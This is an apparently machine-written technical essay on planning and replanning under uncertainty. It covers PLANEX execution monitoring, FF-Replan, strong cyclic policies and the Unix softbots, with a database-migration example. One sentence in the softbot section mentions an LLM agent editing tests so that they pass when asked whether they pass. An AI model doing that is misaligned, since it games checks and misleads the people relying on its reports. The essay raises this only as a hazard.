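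Before every step, PLANEX checks the kernels backward from the goal and stops at the first one that holds. If it is the goal kernel, the task is finished. If it is an action's kernel, PLANEX executes that action. If no kernel holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS. One failed test can rule out several kernels. For example, if *new-copy* is false, the kernels of the goal, *delete-old* and *switch* all fail.

### Skipping, repeating and replanning

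Suppose a nightly job made a complete backup before the agent started, and no orders have come in since the backup. The kernel of *copy* is the latest one that holds, so the agent skips the backup and starts copying.

If the late order arrives at 14:02, after the copy, and the agent checks the state before switching, it finds that *new-copy* and *backup* are both false. Only the kernel of *back-up* holds, so the agent backs up and copies again, which preserves the order that the unmonitored plan lost.

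The order might also arrive after the check but just before the switch. The agent then observes that only *old-data* and *service-new* are true, so no kernel holds. When this happens, PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, because a short detour is often enough to rejoin the old plan. Here the detour is to back up and copy, which makes the kernel of *delete-old* true.

That detour is valid in the model, but it copies data to a server that customers are already using. If *copy* replaces the new server's database, it erases every order placed since the switch. None of the five facts covers those orders, and the original plan didn't need one that did because it never copied after switching. So a new plan can expose a gap in the model that didn't affect the original plan.

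In Fikes's example, Shakey has to push three boxes together using a six-action plan. The system's record of the state puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box and lists a closed door as open.

1. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unrecorded one, photographs it and adds it to the record. PLANEX repeats the action, this time with a route around the obstacle.
2. The first box is not where the record puts it. A photograph shows that it already stands next to the second box, so PLANEX skips the step that would push them together.
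3. The robot reaches the closed door, and no kernel holds. STRIPS finds a five-action detour through two other doors, after which only the last push of the original plan remains.

The 1972 version of PLANEX could also change the objects in a plan without calling STRIPS, because it stored plans with parameters in place of particular rooms and doors. In one experiment, a box blocked the door between the second and third rooms of a route, and PLANEX sent the robot through a fourth room instead.

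### What a true kernel certifies

If a kernel holds in the real system, the actions have the effects listed in the domain model, and nothing else interferes from then on, the rest of the plan will run and reach the goal. The proof is the earlier induction, starting from the observed state instead of s₀.

A validator could do the same job by stepping through the remaining actions from the observed state. Nau describes an agent that does this after every action and replans only if the simulation fails. He also lists a test that compares the observed state with the state predicted after the last action. This test can fail even when the remaining plan would still work. For example, if the old server's disk fails between the copy and the switch, the prediction is wrong because *old-data* is false, but the kernel of *switch* still holds. The agent should still switch, which achieves the goal without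 a deletion.

Accurate observations are harder to obtain than the kernels. PLANEX tested the kernels against a stored record of the state, which the action programs updated from the camera and touch sensors. *Shakey the Robot*, the research institute's report on the project, describes the robot's perception of its environment as limited. In Fikes's scenario, the record lists the door as open until the robot stands in front of it.

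To observe *new-copy*, a software agent must compare the records on two servers, which may take about as long as copying them. If the agent instead infers *new-copy* from the copy command's success message, it will miss the late order and the monitor will allow the deletion. Even an accurate observation can be out of date by the time the next command runs.

### When the domain model is wrong

The monitor computes its kernels from the domain model, so a wrong model gives wrong kernels. Suppose again that the model omits *backup* as a precondition of *delete-old*. Then *backup* disappears from every kernel, and the kernel of *copy* contains only *old-data* and *service-old*. Both are true at the start, so the monitor skips the backup and begins with the copy, even though every observation is accurate. An agent that executed the four-step plan without monitoring would have made the backup.

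An incorrect effect causes a different failure. If the copy tool always leaves out one table, the monitor finds *new-copy* false after every attempt and repeats the copy indefinitely. Replanning does not help, because *copy* is still the only action listed as making *new-copy* true. Fikes and colleagues discuss an action that consistently fails to produce a listed effect. They suggest removing the effect from the description, restricting the preconditions to cases where the action works, or fixing the action itself, but give no algorithm for doing so. The repeated failure is at least visible, whereas with the missing precondition the monitor has no discrepancy to detect, because the deletion has exactly the predicted effects.

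### How an agent can replan forever

An agent can fail to finish even if its model and observations are accurate and nobody interferes. Suppose the shop can move its database to server A or server B, and its one storage volume can be attached to only one server at a time. Either move takes three actions: attach the volume, copy the data and switch the website. The agent makes a new plan after every action. It attaches the volume to A, and the planner then returns the plan for B. The agent moves the volume to B, and the planner returns the plan for A. While this repeats, the agent always has a valid three-action plan but never copies the data.

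This loop can occur with a planner that returns any valid plan, such as a language model that retries until a validator accepts its plan. A planner that always returned a shortest plan would avoid it, because once the volume is attached to A, only two actions remain for A. But a cost-optimal planner can still alternate between the two plans if attaching the volume has zero cost, because the plans then always have equal cost.

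*Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) describes this problem in robots that replan after each action, and proposes a decreasing limit on plan length. In a simple version, the agent adopts a new plan only if it has fewer actions than the plan held before the last action. If the planner finds no such plan, the agent continues with the rest of the old one, which is one action shorter. The plan gets shorter with every action, so an agent that starts with an n-action plan finishes after at most n actions. In the example, the limit after attaching the volume to A is two actions, which rules out the plan for B. The same rule works with action costs if the remaining cost falls by at least some fixed amount each time.

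This proof assumes that the rest of the old plan stays valid. If a late order forces the agent to start again, there may be no plan within the limit, in which case the agent has to raise the limit. If the agent restarts at most k times and no plan has more than L actions, it needs at most (k + 1)L actions in total. But if orders keep arriving before each copy is finished, k has no bound and the agent may copy forever.

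An agent can also get stuck before its first action. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) measured how long routes through changing surroundings stayed valid and found that, on three maps, planning took longer than the resulting plan stayed valid in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases. An agent that simply replans in such cases may never leave its starting point, and limiting plan length does not help.

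*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves a limit on the number of planning episodes for a robot whose planner is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The limit grows linearly with the number of facts and the number of sensing actions, meaning actions that reveal something about the state without changing it. The proof uses a quantity that falls as the robot settles open questions about the state. It assumes that actions work when their preconditions hold and that the planner finds a plan whenever one exists. Since nobody can assume that a foundation model will always find one, the system also caps the number of planner calls and robot actions. These caps ensure that the robot eventually stops, but not that it reaches the goal.

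### Repairing a plan or making a new one

When no kernel holds, PLANEX tries to repair the old plan by finding a way back to it. The result can still be a completely new plan, because the goal is itself one of the kernels that STRIPS tries to reach.

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) proved that repairing a plan is no easier than planning from scratch in the worst case, even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact. A planner could start with an empty goal, which the empty plan achieves, then add the real goal's facts one at a time and repair the plan after each addition. If every repair were easy, planning from scratch would be easy too.

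Replanning can be harder when the new plan must keep as many of the old steps as possible. Nebel and Koehler found a class of tasks in which a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, but deciding whether some plan keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete.

Repair can still be faster on typical tasks. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared a repair method with replanning from scratch in experiments. Repair could produce the new plan more efficiently, and it kept that plan closer to the old one. The paper calls this closeness "stability", a term that *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) traces to an analogy with control theory.

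Stability is valuable when people have already acted on the old plan. If an engineer has approved the move to server A and reserved the storage, repeating the backup and copy leaves less to review than switching to a new plan for server B. Nau also gives existing commitments and resource allocations as reasons to repair a plan, but he notes that an agent that keeps a plan for as long as it works may miss a better one that has since become possible.

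## FF-Replan: replanning with a simplified model of chance

The kernels that PLANEX checks are correct only if every action has the one outcome listed in the domain model. If a command can also fail, an agent can work out in advance what to do after each possible outcome, or it can plan as if it knew the outcomes and replan whenever one differs from what it expected. FF-Replan takes the second approach and won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004.

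In this setting, action a in state s leads to one of several states, each with its own probability, so γ(s, a) no longer gives a single next state. PPDDL, the competition's extension of PDDL, lets a modeller list these outcomes. In the database example, *copy* might make *new-copy* true with probability 0.8 and change nothing with probability 0.2.

### How FF-Replan works

Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe the method as follows.

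1. Replace the probabilistic domain model with a deterministic one.
2. Give that model, the current state and the goal to FF, a fast classical planner.
3. Execute the plan one action at a time and observe the state after each action.
4. If the state differs from the prediction, return to step 2 with the observed state as the new initial state.
5. Stop when the goal is true.

There are two ways to do step 1. The version that won in 2004 keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, so *copy* always succeeds in its model. A later version turns every outcome into a separate deterministic action, so *copy* becomes *copy-works* and *copy-fails*, and the planner can choose between them. If the plan contains *copy-works*, the agent executes the ordinary *copy* command and replans if it fails.

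Both versions find the usual four-step plan for the database, and both copy again after a failure. They differ when the useful outcome is unlikely. In Zeno Travel, a competition domain about flying passengers between cities, each attempt to complete boarding succeeds with probability 1/20. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so the first version has no action that gets anyone onto the plane. It failed in all 30 trials, while the all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30.

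Keeping all outcomes makes the planner too optimistic, because it can pick whichever outcome suits the plan, however unlikely. In the competition's Blocksworld, a robot hand sometimes drops a block onto the table while picking it up. Yoon and colleagues suspect that FF used this accident as a shortcut, since deliberately putting a block on the table takes two actions.

### Results in the planning competitions

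In the 2004 competition, a server sent the current state, the planner replied with an action, and the server drew the outcome at random. Each planner had 15 minutes per problem to run 30 trials. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) reports that ten planners from seven groups took part and that FF-Replan won overall.

The choice of problems favoured FF-Replan. Fourteen of the 20 came from Blocksworld or Boxworld, a delivery domain, and in both domains an accident causes delay but never makes the goal unreachable. FF-Replan succeeded in every trial on 12 of the 14, while the runner-up, mGPT, did so on five. On the other six problems, FF-Replan did worse than most of its competitors. Younes and colleagues had designed several of these to defeat planners that ignore probabilities. The table compares FF-Replan's success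 rates on three of them, and on Zeno Travel, with the best rate any strategy could achieve on average.

| Problem | Likeliest outcome | All outcomes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld: blocks may destroy what they stand on | 10% | 17% | 49% |
| Tireworld: drive to a destination despite flat tyres | 23% | 23% | 57% |
| Towers of Hanoise: move disks that may get lost | 0% | 37% | 62% |
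| Zeno Travel: fly passengers between cities | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In Tireworld, each drive between neighbouring locations causes a flat tyre with probability 0.15, and a flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. The shortest route has nine drives and no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23%. The best strategy takes a longer route past places with spare tyres. FF-Replan plans as if nothing will go wrong, so a spare has no use in its plans. It succeeded in seven of 30 trials, almost exactly the rate for the shortest route, though with so few trials the close match is partly luck.

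The 2006 competition had nine domains with 15 problems each, for a total of 4,050 trials per planner. Bonet and Givan (2006) report in *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* that the planner FPG won, with 54.29% of trials successful. FF-Replan was not an official entry, but the success rates that Yoon and colleagues report for its all-outcomes version average about 77% across the nine domains. The version that had won in 2004 would have averaged about 41%, because it failed completely in three domains.

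Five of the 2006 domains contained dead ends, and the all-outcomes version still had the best success rate in three of them. Yoon and colleagues think the main reason was speed. Many competing planners tried to find good decisions for a large part of the state space, whereas FF searched only for a plan from the current state. The problems were also easier than they looked. Exploding Blocksworld was much less dangerous than in 2004, and many Tireworld problems did not require a careful choice of route. On those that did, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky in getting few flat tyres.

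Robust-FF, an extension of the method, won the competition in 2008. It plans in advance for the unexpected states that are most likely to occur.

### When ignoring probabilities is costly

FF-Replan's success suggested that probabilistic planning might need little more than a good classical planner. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, objected that the competition problems had hidden the method's main weakness. They defined a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which a planner that discards the probabilities can lose to one that uses them. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions:

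- more than one route leads to the goal;
- the agent's choice of action affects which route it takes, so the difference isn't only luck;
- there is a dead end that one action makes more likely than another does, although the goal can still be reached after either action.

In Little and Thiebaux's simplest example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works but takes two actions, because the person must then climb down the ladder. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action but ends in a fatal fall 40% of the time. The first version of FF-Replan treats this climb as safe because success is the most likely outcome. The second version includes the fall as a possible outcome but plans with the successful one, so both versions choose to climb down without the ladder.

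The same thing can happen in a database, and the risk grows with repetition. Suppose an agent has to convert ten tables to a new format. For each table it can do one of two things:

- convert the table in place, which takes one action and destroys the table 10% of the time;
- export the table and import it in the new format, which takes two actions and always works.

A replanner that prefers short plans converts all ten tables in place. Each conversion succeeds with probability 0.9, so the whole job succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Exporting and importing the tables would take 20 actions instead of ten but would always succeed. Replanning never helps here, because the only unexpected outcome is the loss of a table, and no plan can reach the goal after that. An execution monitor like PLANEX would not help either, since every kernel holds until the table is lost.

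Someone watching the agent might not notice the problem for a while, because the agent succeeds on nine tables out of ten. The chance that it has lost at least one passes 50% only after seven tables.

Including the probabilities in the action costs fixes this case. If an outcome with probability p has a cost of −ln p, the lowest-cost plan is the one whose exact sequence of outcomes is most likely. Converting in place then has a cost of about 0.11, while exporting and importing has a cost of 0. Little and Thiebaux also considered this variant, and it makes the right choice in the roof example. But it scores a single sequence of outcomes, not the total chance of success. Suppose one command copies a database to either of two equally good data centres, chosen at random, and never fails. Another command succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise destroys the data. Each outcome of the first command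 has a cost of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, while success with the second has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The planner chooses the dangerous command because neither outcome of the safe one is as likely on its own.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and proposed two remedies. One is hindsight optimisation, in which the planner samples many possible futures at random, makes a plan for each as if it knew that future, and takes the most common first action. This stops the planner from choosing convenient outcomes, but it would still get the tables wrong, because in-place conversion works in 90% of the sampled futures and is the shortest plan in each of those.

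The other remedy, policy rollout, handles the tables correctly. It simulates each available action many times, lets FF-Replan continue from the result, and compares the average number of steps. If a run that never reaches the goal counts as 100 steps, converting one table in place averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 steps, compared with two for exporting and importing. A prototype performed significantly better than FF-Replan in the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld. However, rollout needs a simulator with roughly correct probabilities, and few people could say how often a given shell command destroys data.

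### When replanning is certain to succeed

Without dead ends, a bad outcome only delays the agent. In the lecture slides *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, Sardiña (2025) gives the general result that replanning eventually reaches the goal "under mild assumptions" if no dead end is reachable. The following assumptions are sufficient.

1. The system has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current state after every action.
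2. No sequence of actions and outcomes leads from the initial state to a dead end.
3. Each time the agent executes an action, every outcome listed in the domain model has a probability of at least some fixed number p > 0, whatever has happened before. Outcomes that are not listed never occur.
4. The planner considers all outcomes and always finds a plan if there is one. No plan has more than L actions.
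5. The agent keeps its plan until an outcome differs from the one the plan assumed.

Under these conditions, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. An attempt runs from one planning episode to the next. Condition 2 ensures that the goal is reachable at the start of each attempt, so the planner returns a plan of at most L actions. With probability at least q = pᴸ, every action has the outcome the plan assumes and the agent reaches the goal. Otherwise, the agent ends up in another state that is not a dead end, and a new attempt begins. The probability that m attempts in a row fail is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. The expected number of attempts is at most 1/q, and the expected number of actions is at most L/q.

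This bound is usually far too pessimistic. For p = 0.75 and L = 20, it allows about 6,300 actions, because the proof assumes that every unexpected outcome undoes all the earlier work. In Blocksworld, recovering from a dropped block typically takes only a few actions.

Conditions 4 and 5 each rule out a failure described earlier. Zeno Travel has no dead ends, but the most-likely-outcome version violates condition 4 and never finds a plan. The agent that kept moving its storage volume between two servers violates condition 5 because it replaced its plan after every step.

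Condition 4 is also too strong for a language model that proposes plans to a validator, since the loop can end without a valid plan. But the agent can ask again, and the result still holds if the chance of getting a valid plan stays above some fixed positive number in every state the agent may reach.

The second condition is the hardest to satisfy in ordinary software. Deleting the only copy of a file, sending an email and revoking one's own access can all lead to dead ends. Engineers can remove some of these dead ends by making actions reversible, for example with snapshots.

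### Plans with branches and loops

An agent can also deal with uncertain outcomes before it starts. Instead of a fixed sequence, the planner then produces a policy, which assigns an action to each state that the agent might encounter. Sardiña's slides distinguish three kinds of policy:

- A weak policy reaches the goal in at least one possible run.
- A strong policy reaches the goal in every possible run, within a known maximum number of actions.
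- A strong cyclic policy may contain loops, but from every state it can lead to, some continuation of the policy reaches the goal.

In 2003, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues published algorithms for finding all three kinds of policy. A plan from FF-Replan's all-outcomes model corresponds to a weak policy, because it reaches the goal if every action has the desired outcome.

For the database, suppose again that *copy* either works or changes nothing. The following policy is strong cyclic.

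| Observed state | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| No *backup* | back-up | *backup* becomes true |
| *backup*, but no *new-copy* | copy | *new-copy* becomes true, or nothing changes |
| *new-copy* and *service-old* | switch | *service-new* replaces *service-old* |
| *new-copy*, *service-new* and *old-data* | delete-old | *old-data* becomes false, which achieves the goal |

The policy is not strong, because the copy could fail any number of times. If the agent also had an action that always succeeds in loading the backup onto the new server, it could use that action instead of *copy*. The policy would then be strong and need exactly four actions.

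Classical planners can help find strong cyclic policies too. Sardiña describes PRP, a planner that Muise, McIlraith and Beck introduced in 2012. Like FF-Replan, it starts with a classical plan in the all-outcomes model. It then plans from each state that the other possible outcomes of the plan's actions would lead to. If it reaches a state from which no classical plan exists, it forbids the action that led there and starts again. It finishes when the policy covers every outcome.

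On the ten tables, PRP would first plan to convert a table in place. It would then consider the outcome in which the table is destroyed, find no plan from there, and forbid in-place conversion. The resulting policy exports and imports every table. FF-Replan's all-outcomes model includes the same possible outcomes, but FF-Replan doesn't examine the bad one until it has happened.

The drawback is that the planner may have to do a lot of work before the first action. Deciding whether a suitable policy exists can be complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. Policies can also be very large, and PRP slows down when many actions can lead to dead ends, because it repeatedly has to discard its work.

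Sometimes no strong cyclic policy exists. In the 2004 Tireworld problem, for example, every route includes some risk of being stranded, so the best an agent can do is make that risk small. To do that, it needs the probabilities, which strong and strong cyclic planning do not use. PRP treats an action as equally unacceptable whether it leads to a dead end once in a billion times or half the time.

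### Fair outcomes and software bugs

A strong cyclic policy is certain to succeed only if outcomes are fair. Roughly, an agent that keeps trying the same action in the same state must eventually see each of its possible outcomes. More precisely, if a run executes the policy's action in some state infinitely often, each of the action's listed outcomes must occur there infinitely often.

With finitely many states, every fair run of a strong cyclic policy reaches the goal. A run that never reached it would go on forever and visit some state infinitely often. By fairness, it would also visit every possible next state infinitely often, and every state after those. But one of these continuations leads to the goal, so the run would have to reach it.

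Rolling a die until it shows a six is fair. If every outcome has a fixed positive probability each time, as in condition 3 above, unfair runs have probability zero. A network fault that lasts a few seconds is close enough to this condition that copying again is sensible.

Suppose instead that the copy tool has a deterministic bug that crashes it whenever a record contains a certain character, and that the shop's database has such a record. The domain model lists success and failure as possible outcomes, and both do occur across many databases, but on this one every attempt fails. The only run that can happen is the one in which the agent copies forever, and that run is unfair because success never occurs in it. The policy in the table above is still strong cyclic in the model, but it never reaches the goal on this database.

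The outcome looks random only because the model leaves out a fact that determines it, namely whether the database contains the character. Since retrying does not change that fact, a success rate measured across databases says little about the next attempt on the same one. Suppose 5% of databases trigger the bug, and on the rest each attempt fails independently with probability 10%. After k failures in a row, the probability that the bug is responsible is

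0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵏ).

This is about 34% after one failure, 84% after two and 98% after three. One retry is reasonable with these numbers, but after three failures the agent should read the error message or try another tool.

Retrying can also fail because of what the agent does between attempts. In Sardiña's example, a robot must reach either end of a corridor of unknown length. It succeeds if it keeps moving left. If it alternates between left and right, it may never reach a wall, even though this policy is also strong cyclic in a model that records only whether a wall is beside the robot. The fairness assumption for moving left holds only if the robot doesn't also keep moving right.

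The same pattern occurs in software. A large copy that resumes where it stopped will finish after enough attempts. But if the agent deletes the partial copy after each failure, every attempt starts from zero and the copy may never finish.

Rodriguez and colleagues developed a planner in 2021 that lets the modeller state such conditions. The modeller can declare each action fair, unfair, or fair only if the agent eventually stops doing certain things. If no action is fair, the policy has to be strong. For the database, declaring *copy* unfair would rule out the policy that simply repeats it. The planner would have to use the action that loads the backup. If the agent had no such action, the planner would report before execution that it cannot guarantee success.

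## The Unix and Internet softbots: planning in software with incomplete information

FF-Replan could not predict the outcomes of its actions, but it learned the complete state after each one. An agent in a Unix shell never learns the complete state. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built planners for this setting and called them softbots, short for software robots. A softbot sends commands to a computer and interprets the replies. Some commands change the system, such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file. Others are sensing actions, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a directory.

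*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes Rodney, the first working softbot. Users could ask it to keep every file in a shared directory readable by their group, or to compress at midnight all files over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. Rodney's knowledge of the system was always incomplete, because no agent can know the names of all files on all the machines it can reach. That knowledge also went out of date as other users logged in and out and renamed or deleted files.

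### Finding something out and bringing it about

STRIPS treats unlisted facts as false, a rule called the closed-world assumption. In a file system, an agent following this rule would conclude that a file it has not seen does not exist. Rodney's action language, UWL, therefore has a third truth value, "unknown". Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues specified UWL in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (1992).

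UWL also distinguishes effects that change the system from effects that change only what the agent knows. The command `wc`, which counts the characters, words and lines in a file, has only effects of the latter kind. The counts are not available until the command has run, so the plan contains placeholders for them. Goals and preconditions carry one of three labels:

- *satisfy* P: P must be true, and the agent may either make it true or observe that it already is;
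- *find-out* P: the agent must determine that P is true without changing it;
- *hands-off* P: the plan must not change P.

Suppose a user wants to delete the file named *core-dump*. The agent first has to identify that file. If this subgoal were labeled *satisfy*, the agent could rename *paper.tex* to *core-dump* and then delete it. The label *find-out* requires the agent to search for the file that already has that name.

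A plan validator would not catch this mistake, because a file with the right name does exist after the renaming. Classical planning doesn't need to distinguish between finding out whether something is true and making it true, because the planner already knows the whole state. An LLM agent does need this distinction. For example, if a user asks whether a program's tests pass, the agent should not edit the tests to make them pass.

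The preconditions of `wc` use both kinds of label. Rodney had to find out the file's name and directory, and could not meet these preconditions by moving or renaming the file. But it could change its own working directory or make the file readable, because those preconditions are labeled *satisfy*.

Some requests require an agent to find out a fact and then change it. For example, to find the file now named *paper.tex* and rename it *kr.tex*, an agent must not change the name until it has found the file. *Leap Before You Look* describes a planner whose language, SADL, builds on UWL and can express this goal.

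### Conformant and contingent plans

Suppose the agent in the database example does not know whether last night's job made a complete backup, so *backup* is unknown at the start. A conformant plan works from every possible initial state without sensing. The usual four-step plan is conformant here, because *back-up* makes *backup* true whether or not it was true before. Some Unix commands suit such plans. For example, `mkdir -p reports` creates a directory if it is missing and leaves an existing one alone.

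A contingent plan includes sensing actions and branches on their results. For example, the agent would look for a complete backup, start copying if it found one, and back up first if it did not. This could save hours if backups are slow. Every branch must reach the goal, and the agent must have observed enough to know which branch to take. *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* pointed out that planning programs were already generating such plans without a clear general definition of when one is correct. It gave a definition that treats plans as small programs with branches and loops.

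A planner that does not know the state has to reason about the set of states the system might be in, called a belief state. *Planning with Incomplete Information* treats this as a search through belief states. An action leads from one belief state to another, and an observation rules out some of the possibilities. The 32 states of the database example give more than four billion belief states, and k facts give almost 2 to the power 2ᵏ.

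The midpoint search that solves classical planning in polynomial memory also works on belief states, but with k facts it needs about 2ᵏ levels instead of k, and each stored belief state can take 2ᵏ bits. Its memory use therefore grows exponentially with k. In 1999, Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson showed that the worst case does require exponential memory. Jussi Rintanen settled the complexity of contingent planning in 2004.

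| Kind of planning | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Classical | PSPACE-complete |
| Conformant | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent, one outcome per action | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent, several outcomes per action | 2-EXPTIME-complete (doubly exponential time) |

Conformant planning is provably harder than classical planning in the worst case, because conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and EXPSPACE is known to be larger than PSPACE.

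Planning is harder when an action's effects depend on facts the agent doesn't know. Suppose an agent is at most five levels below the root directory, doesn't know exactly where, and wants to reach the root. The command `cd ..` moves up one level and has no effect at the root, so repeating it five times works from any starting point, although `cd /` would do it in one step. To verify the five-step plan, a planner has to track every directory the agent could be in, because the agent's location may remain uncertain until the last command.

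If each action has the same effects in every state where it can be executed, and the unknown facts are independent of one another, the planner only needs to label each fact true, false or unknown, as UWL does. It can then treat "known to be true" and "known to be false" as ordinary facts, and conformant planning is no harder than classical planning.

Contingent plans can also become too large. Ten yes-or-no observations in a row can produce 1,024 branches, and some observations have more possible outcomes than a planner can practically list. Etzioni and colleagues give the example of trying to write out in advance the right series of `cd` and `ls` commands for a remote machine whose directories are unknown.

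An agent can also guess an unknown fact and replan if the guess proves wrong. Etzioni and colleagues consider this reasonable for a file's permissions, because a wrong guess produces an error message. Guessing makes no sense when the user has asked where a file is.

### Planning the rest after looking

Rodney and its successors alternated between planning and execution. They could run a sensing command while the plan was still incomplete and use the result to plan the remaining steps. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how this works for a request to send some budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University.

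1. The softbot may know one Mitchell at CMU, but it cannot conclude that there is only one.
2. It runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which lists the people there with that name.
3. It records them, and also records that it now knows every Mitchell at CMU.
4. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.
5. It then plans the delivery, which may require finding an email address and a suitable file format.

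No conformant plan could do this, because the softbot cannot put an address into a command before finding it. A contingent plan would need a branch for every address Mitchell might have. If the user had left out "at CMU", the softbot would have estimated that the search would take too much work and asked for more information.

The disadvantage is that the agent acts before it knows whether the rest of the task is possible. When a command failed, Rodney's planner backtracked to an earlier decision and tried an alternative, but backtracking could not restore a deleted file. Golden, Etzioni and Weld accept in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (1994) that contingent planning suits critical tasks with irreversible actions, but they found the exponential growth in planning time daunting.

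### Local closed-world knowledge

An agent that treats every unseen fact as unknown has trouble finishing a search. If it looks through a directory and doesn't find *budget.tex*, it still can't conclude that the file is absent, so it has a reason to look again. It also can't be sure that it has printed all the files in a directory, because there may be others.

The planner XII, which Golden and colleagues built for the Unix softbot, solves this by recording where its knowledge is complete. After running `ls -a /tex`, which lists every file in the directory */tex*, XII stores the listed files and a statement that the list is complete. This statement, called local closed-world knowledge, replaces an endless list of statements that particular files are absent.

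To determine whether a fact is true, XII first looks for it among the stored facts and returns its value, true or false, if it is there. Otherwise, XII checks whether a closed-world statement covers the fact, and treats it as false if one does and unknown if none does. If a listing of */tex* doesn't include *budget.tex*, the agent can conclude that the file is not in */tex*, but it learns nothing about */papers*.

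Closed-world statements have to change when the system does. Suppose */tex* contains *paper.tex* and *proofs.tex*, and the agent runs five commands.

| Command | Knows all files in /tex | Knows all their lengths | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| List */tex* with lengths | yes | yes | The listing is complete |
| Move *proofs.tex* out | yes | yes | The agent still knows everything about the remaining file |
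| Move *notes.txt* in, length unknown | yes | no | The new file has a property the agent has not observed |
| Measure *notes.txt* | yes | yes | The missing length is now known |
| Compress *paper.tex* | yes | no | The old length is wrong and the new one is unknown |

Golden and colleagues call the loss after the third command "domain growth" and the loss after the fifth "information loss". If a later step depends on knowing all the lengths, XII treats either loss as a conflict in the plan. It can move the command that causes the loss before the listing or after the step that needs the lengths. It can also add another observation when a new file arrives, or make sure the affected file is outside the directory at the time.

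Closed-world knowledge lets a planner handle goals about "all" objects of some kind. To print all files in */papers*, XII lists the directory, then plans to print each file it has found. The agent doesn't always need the listing. To make all files in a directory readable by a group, it can run `chmod g+r *`, which changes every matching file, whether or not the agent knows its name.

Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of file searches and file moves on a real Unix system and ran each set with and without this mechanism.

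| Problem set | Closed-world knowledge | Plans examined | Commands executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The difference is much larger in the set with nine unsolvable problems. When no matching file exists, an agent with closed-world knowledge can stop as soon as that knowledge covers the places in question, while an agent without it keeps looking. The figures without closed-world knowledge are too low, because the softbot hit a 100-second limit on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. Updating the records added less than 15% to the work per plan. The softbot kept its knowledge from one problem to the next, so part of the saving depends on a series of related tasks.

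XII reasons about completeness using fixed rules. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas later gave a more general method in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* that is sound, complete and still tractable. Language models are less consistent. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell false from unknown when only some records are complete. In one item, a service may be deployed if it has approval. The records of approvals and of permitted deployments are both complete, and Service F has no approval. The statement that Service F may be deployed is therefore false, but a common error is to answer "unknown".

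On questions where the relevant record was complete, six models scored between 4.5% (Llama Scout) and 99.7% (Llama Maverick), with DeepSeek Pro at 62%. An agent that answers "unknown" unnecessarily mostly ends up making redundant checks. Treating a partial list as complete is more dangerous.

### What the soundness claims assumed

Etzioni and Weld state that modern planning algorithms are sound "modulo certain explicit assumptions". For XII, Golden and colleagues assume that everything the agent believes is correct, that the command descriptions list all effects, and that no outside event invalidates the agent's information. They take the last assumption to mean that the system changes more slowly than XII plans and executes.

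On a shared computer, another user can change a file between XII's check and its action. Suppose the agent lists */tex*, finds no file called *final.tex* and plans to rename *draft.tex* to *final.tex*. A colleague then saves a new *final.tex* in the same directory. The agent's closed-world statement is now false, and `mv` can overwrite the colleague's file. The softbot reduced this risk by giving its beliefs expiry times and checking again when they expired. A shorter expiry time reduces the gap between checking and acting but does not eliminate it. The softbot could also recover from errors caused by wrong beliefs, but here the command succeeds and produces no error.

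Rodney did respond to some outside events. A separate component, the goal manager, periodically checked whether a printer had run out of paper or a particular user had logged in and, if so, started the actions that Rodney's user had requested. This was useful for long-running tasks, but it did not protect against changes between checks.

Descriptions of sensing commands have to be as accurate as those of commands that change things. Without the option `-a`, `ls` omits files whose names begin with a dot. If a description claimed that plain `ls` returns a complete list, the agent would wrongly conclude that a settings file called *.env* did not exist. It is easy to make the same mistake with a web service that returns only the first 100 matches. An incomplete listing gives no sign of the error, unlike a command that fails outright, which Etzioni, Lesh and Segal take as a sign that the command's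 description or the softbot's picture of the system is wrong. Rodney, however, only backtracked after such a failure and did not look for the fault.

Completeness is hard even to define for an agent that acts while it plans. Golden and colleagues mention the story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the other door wins, so a successful plan exists, and by the usual definition a complete planner must return a plan that is guaranteed to work. But the man can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, and he can't recover from a wrong choice.

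### Constraints on side effects

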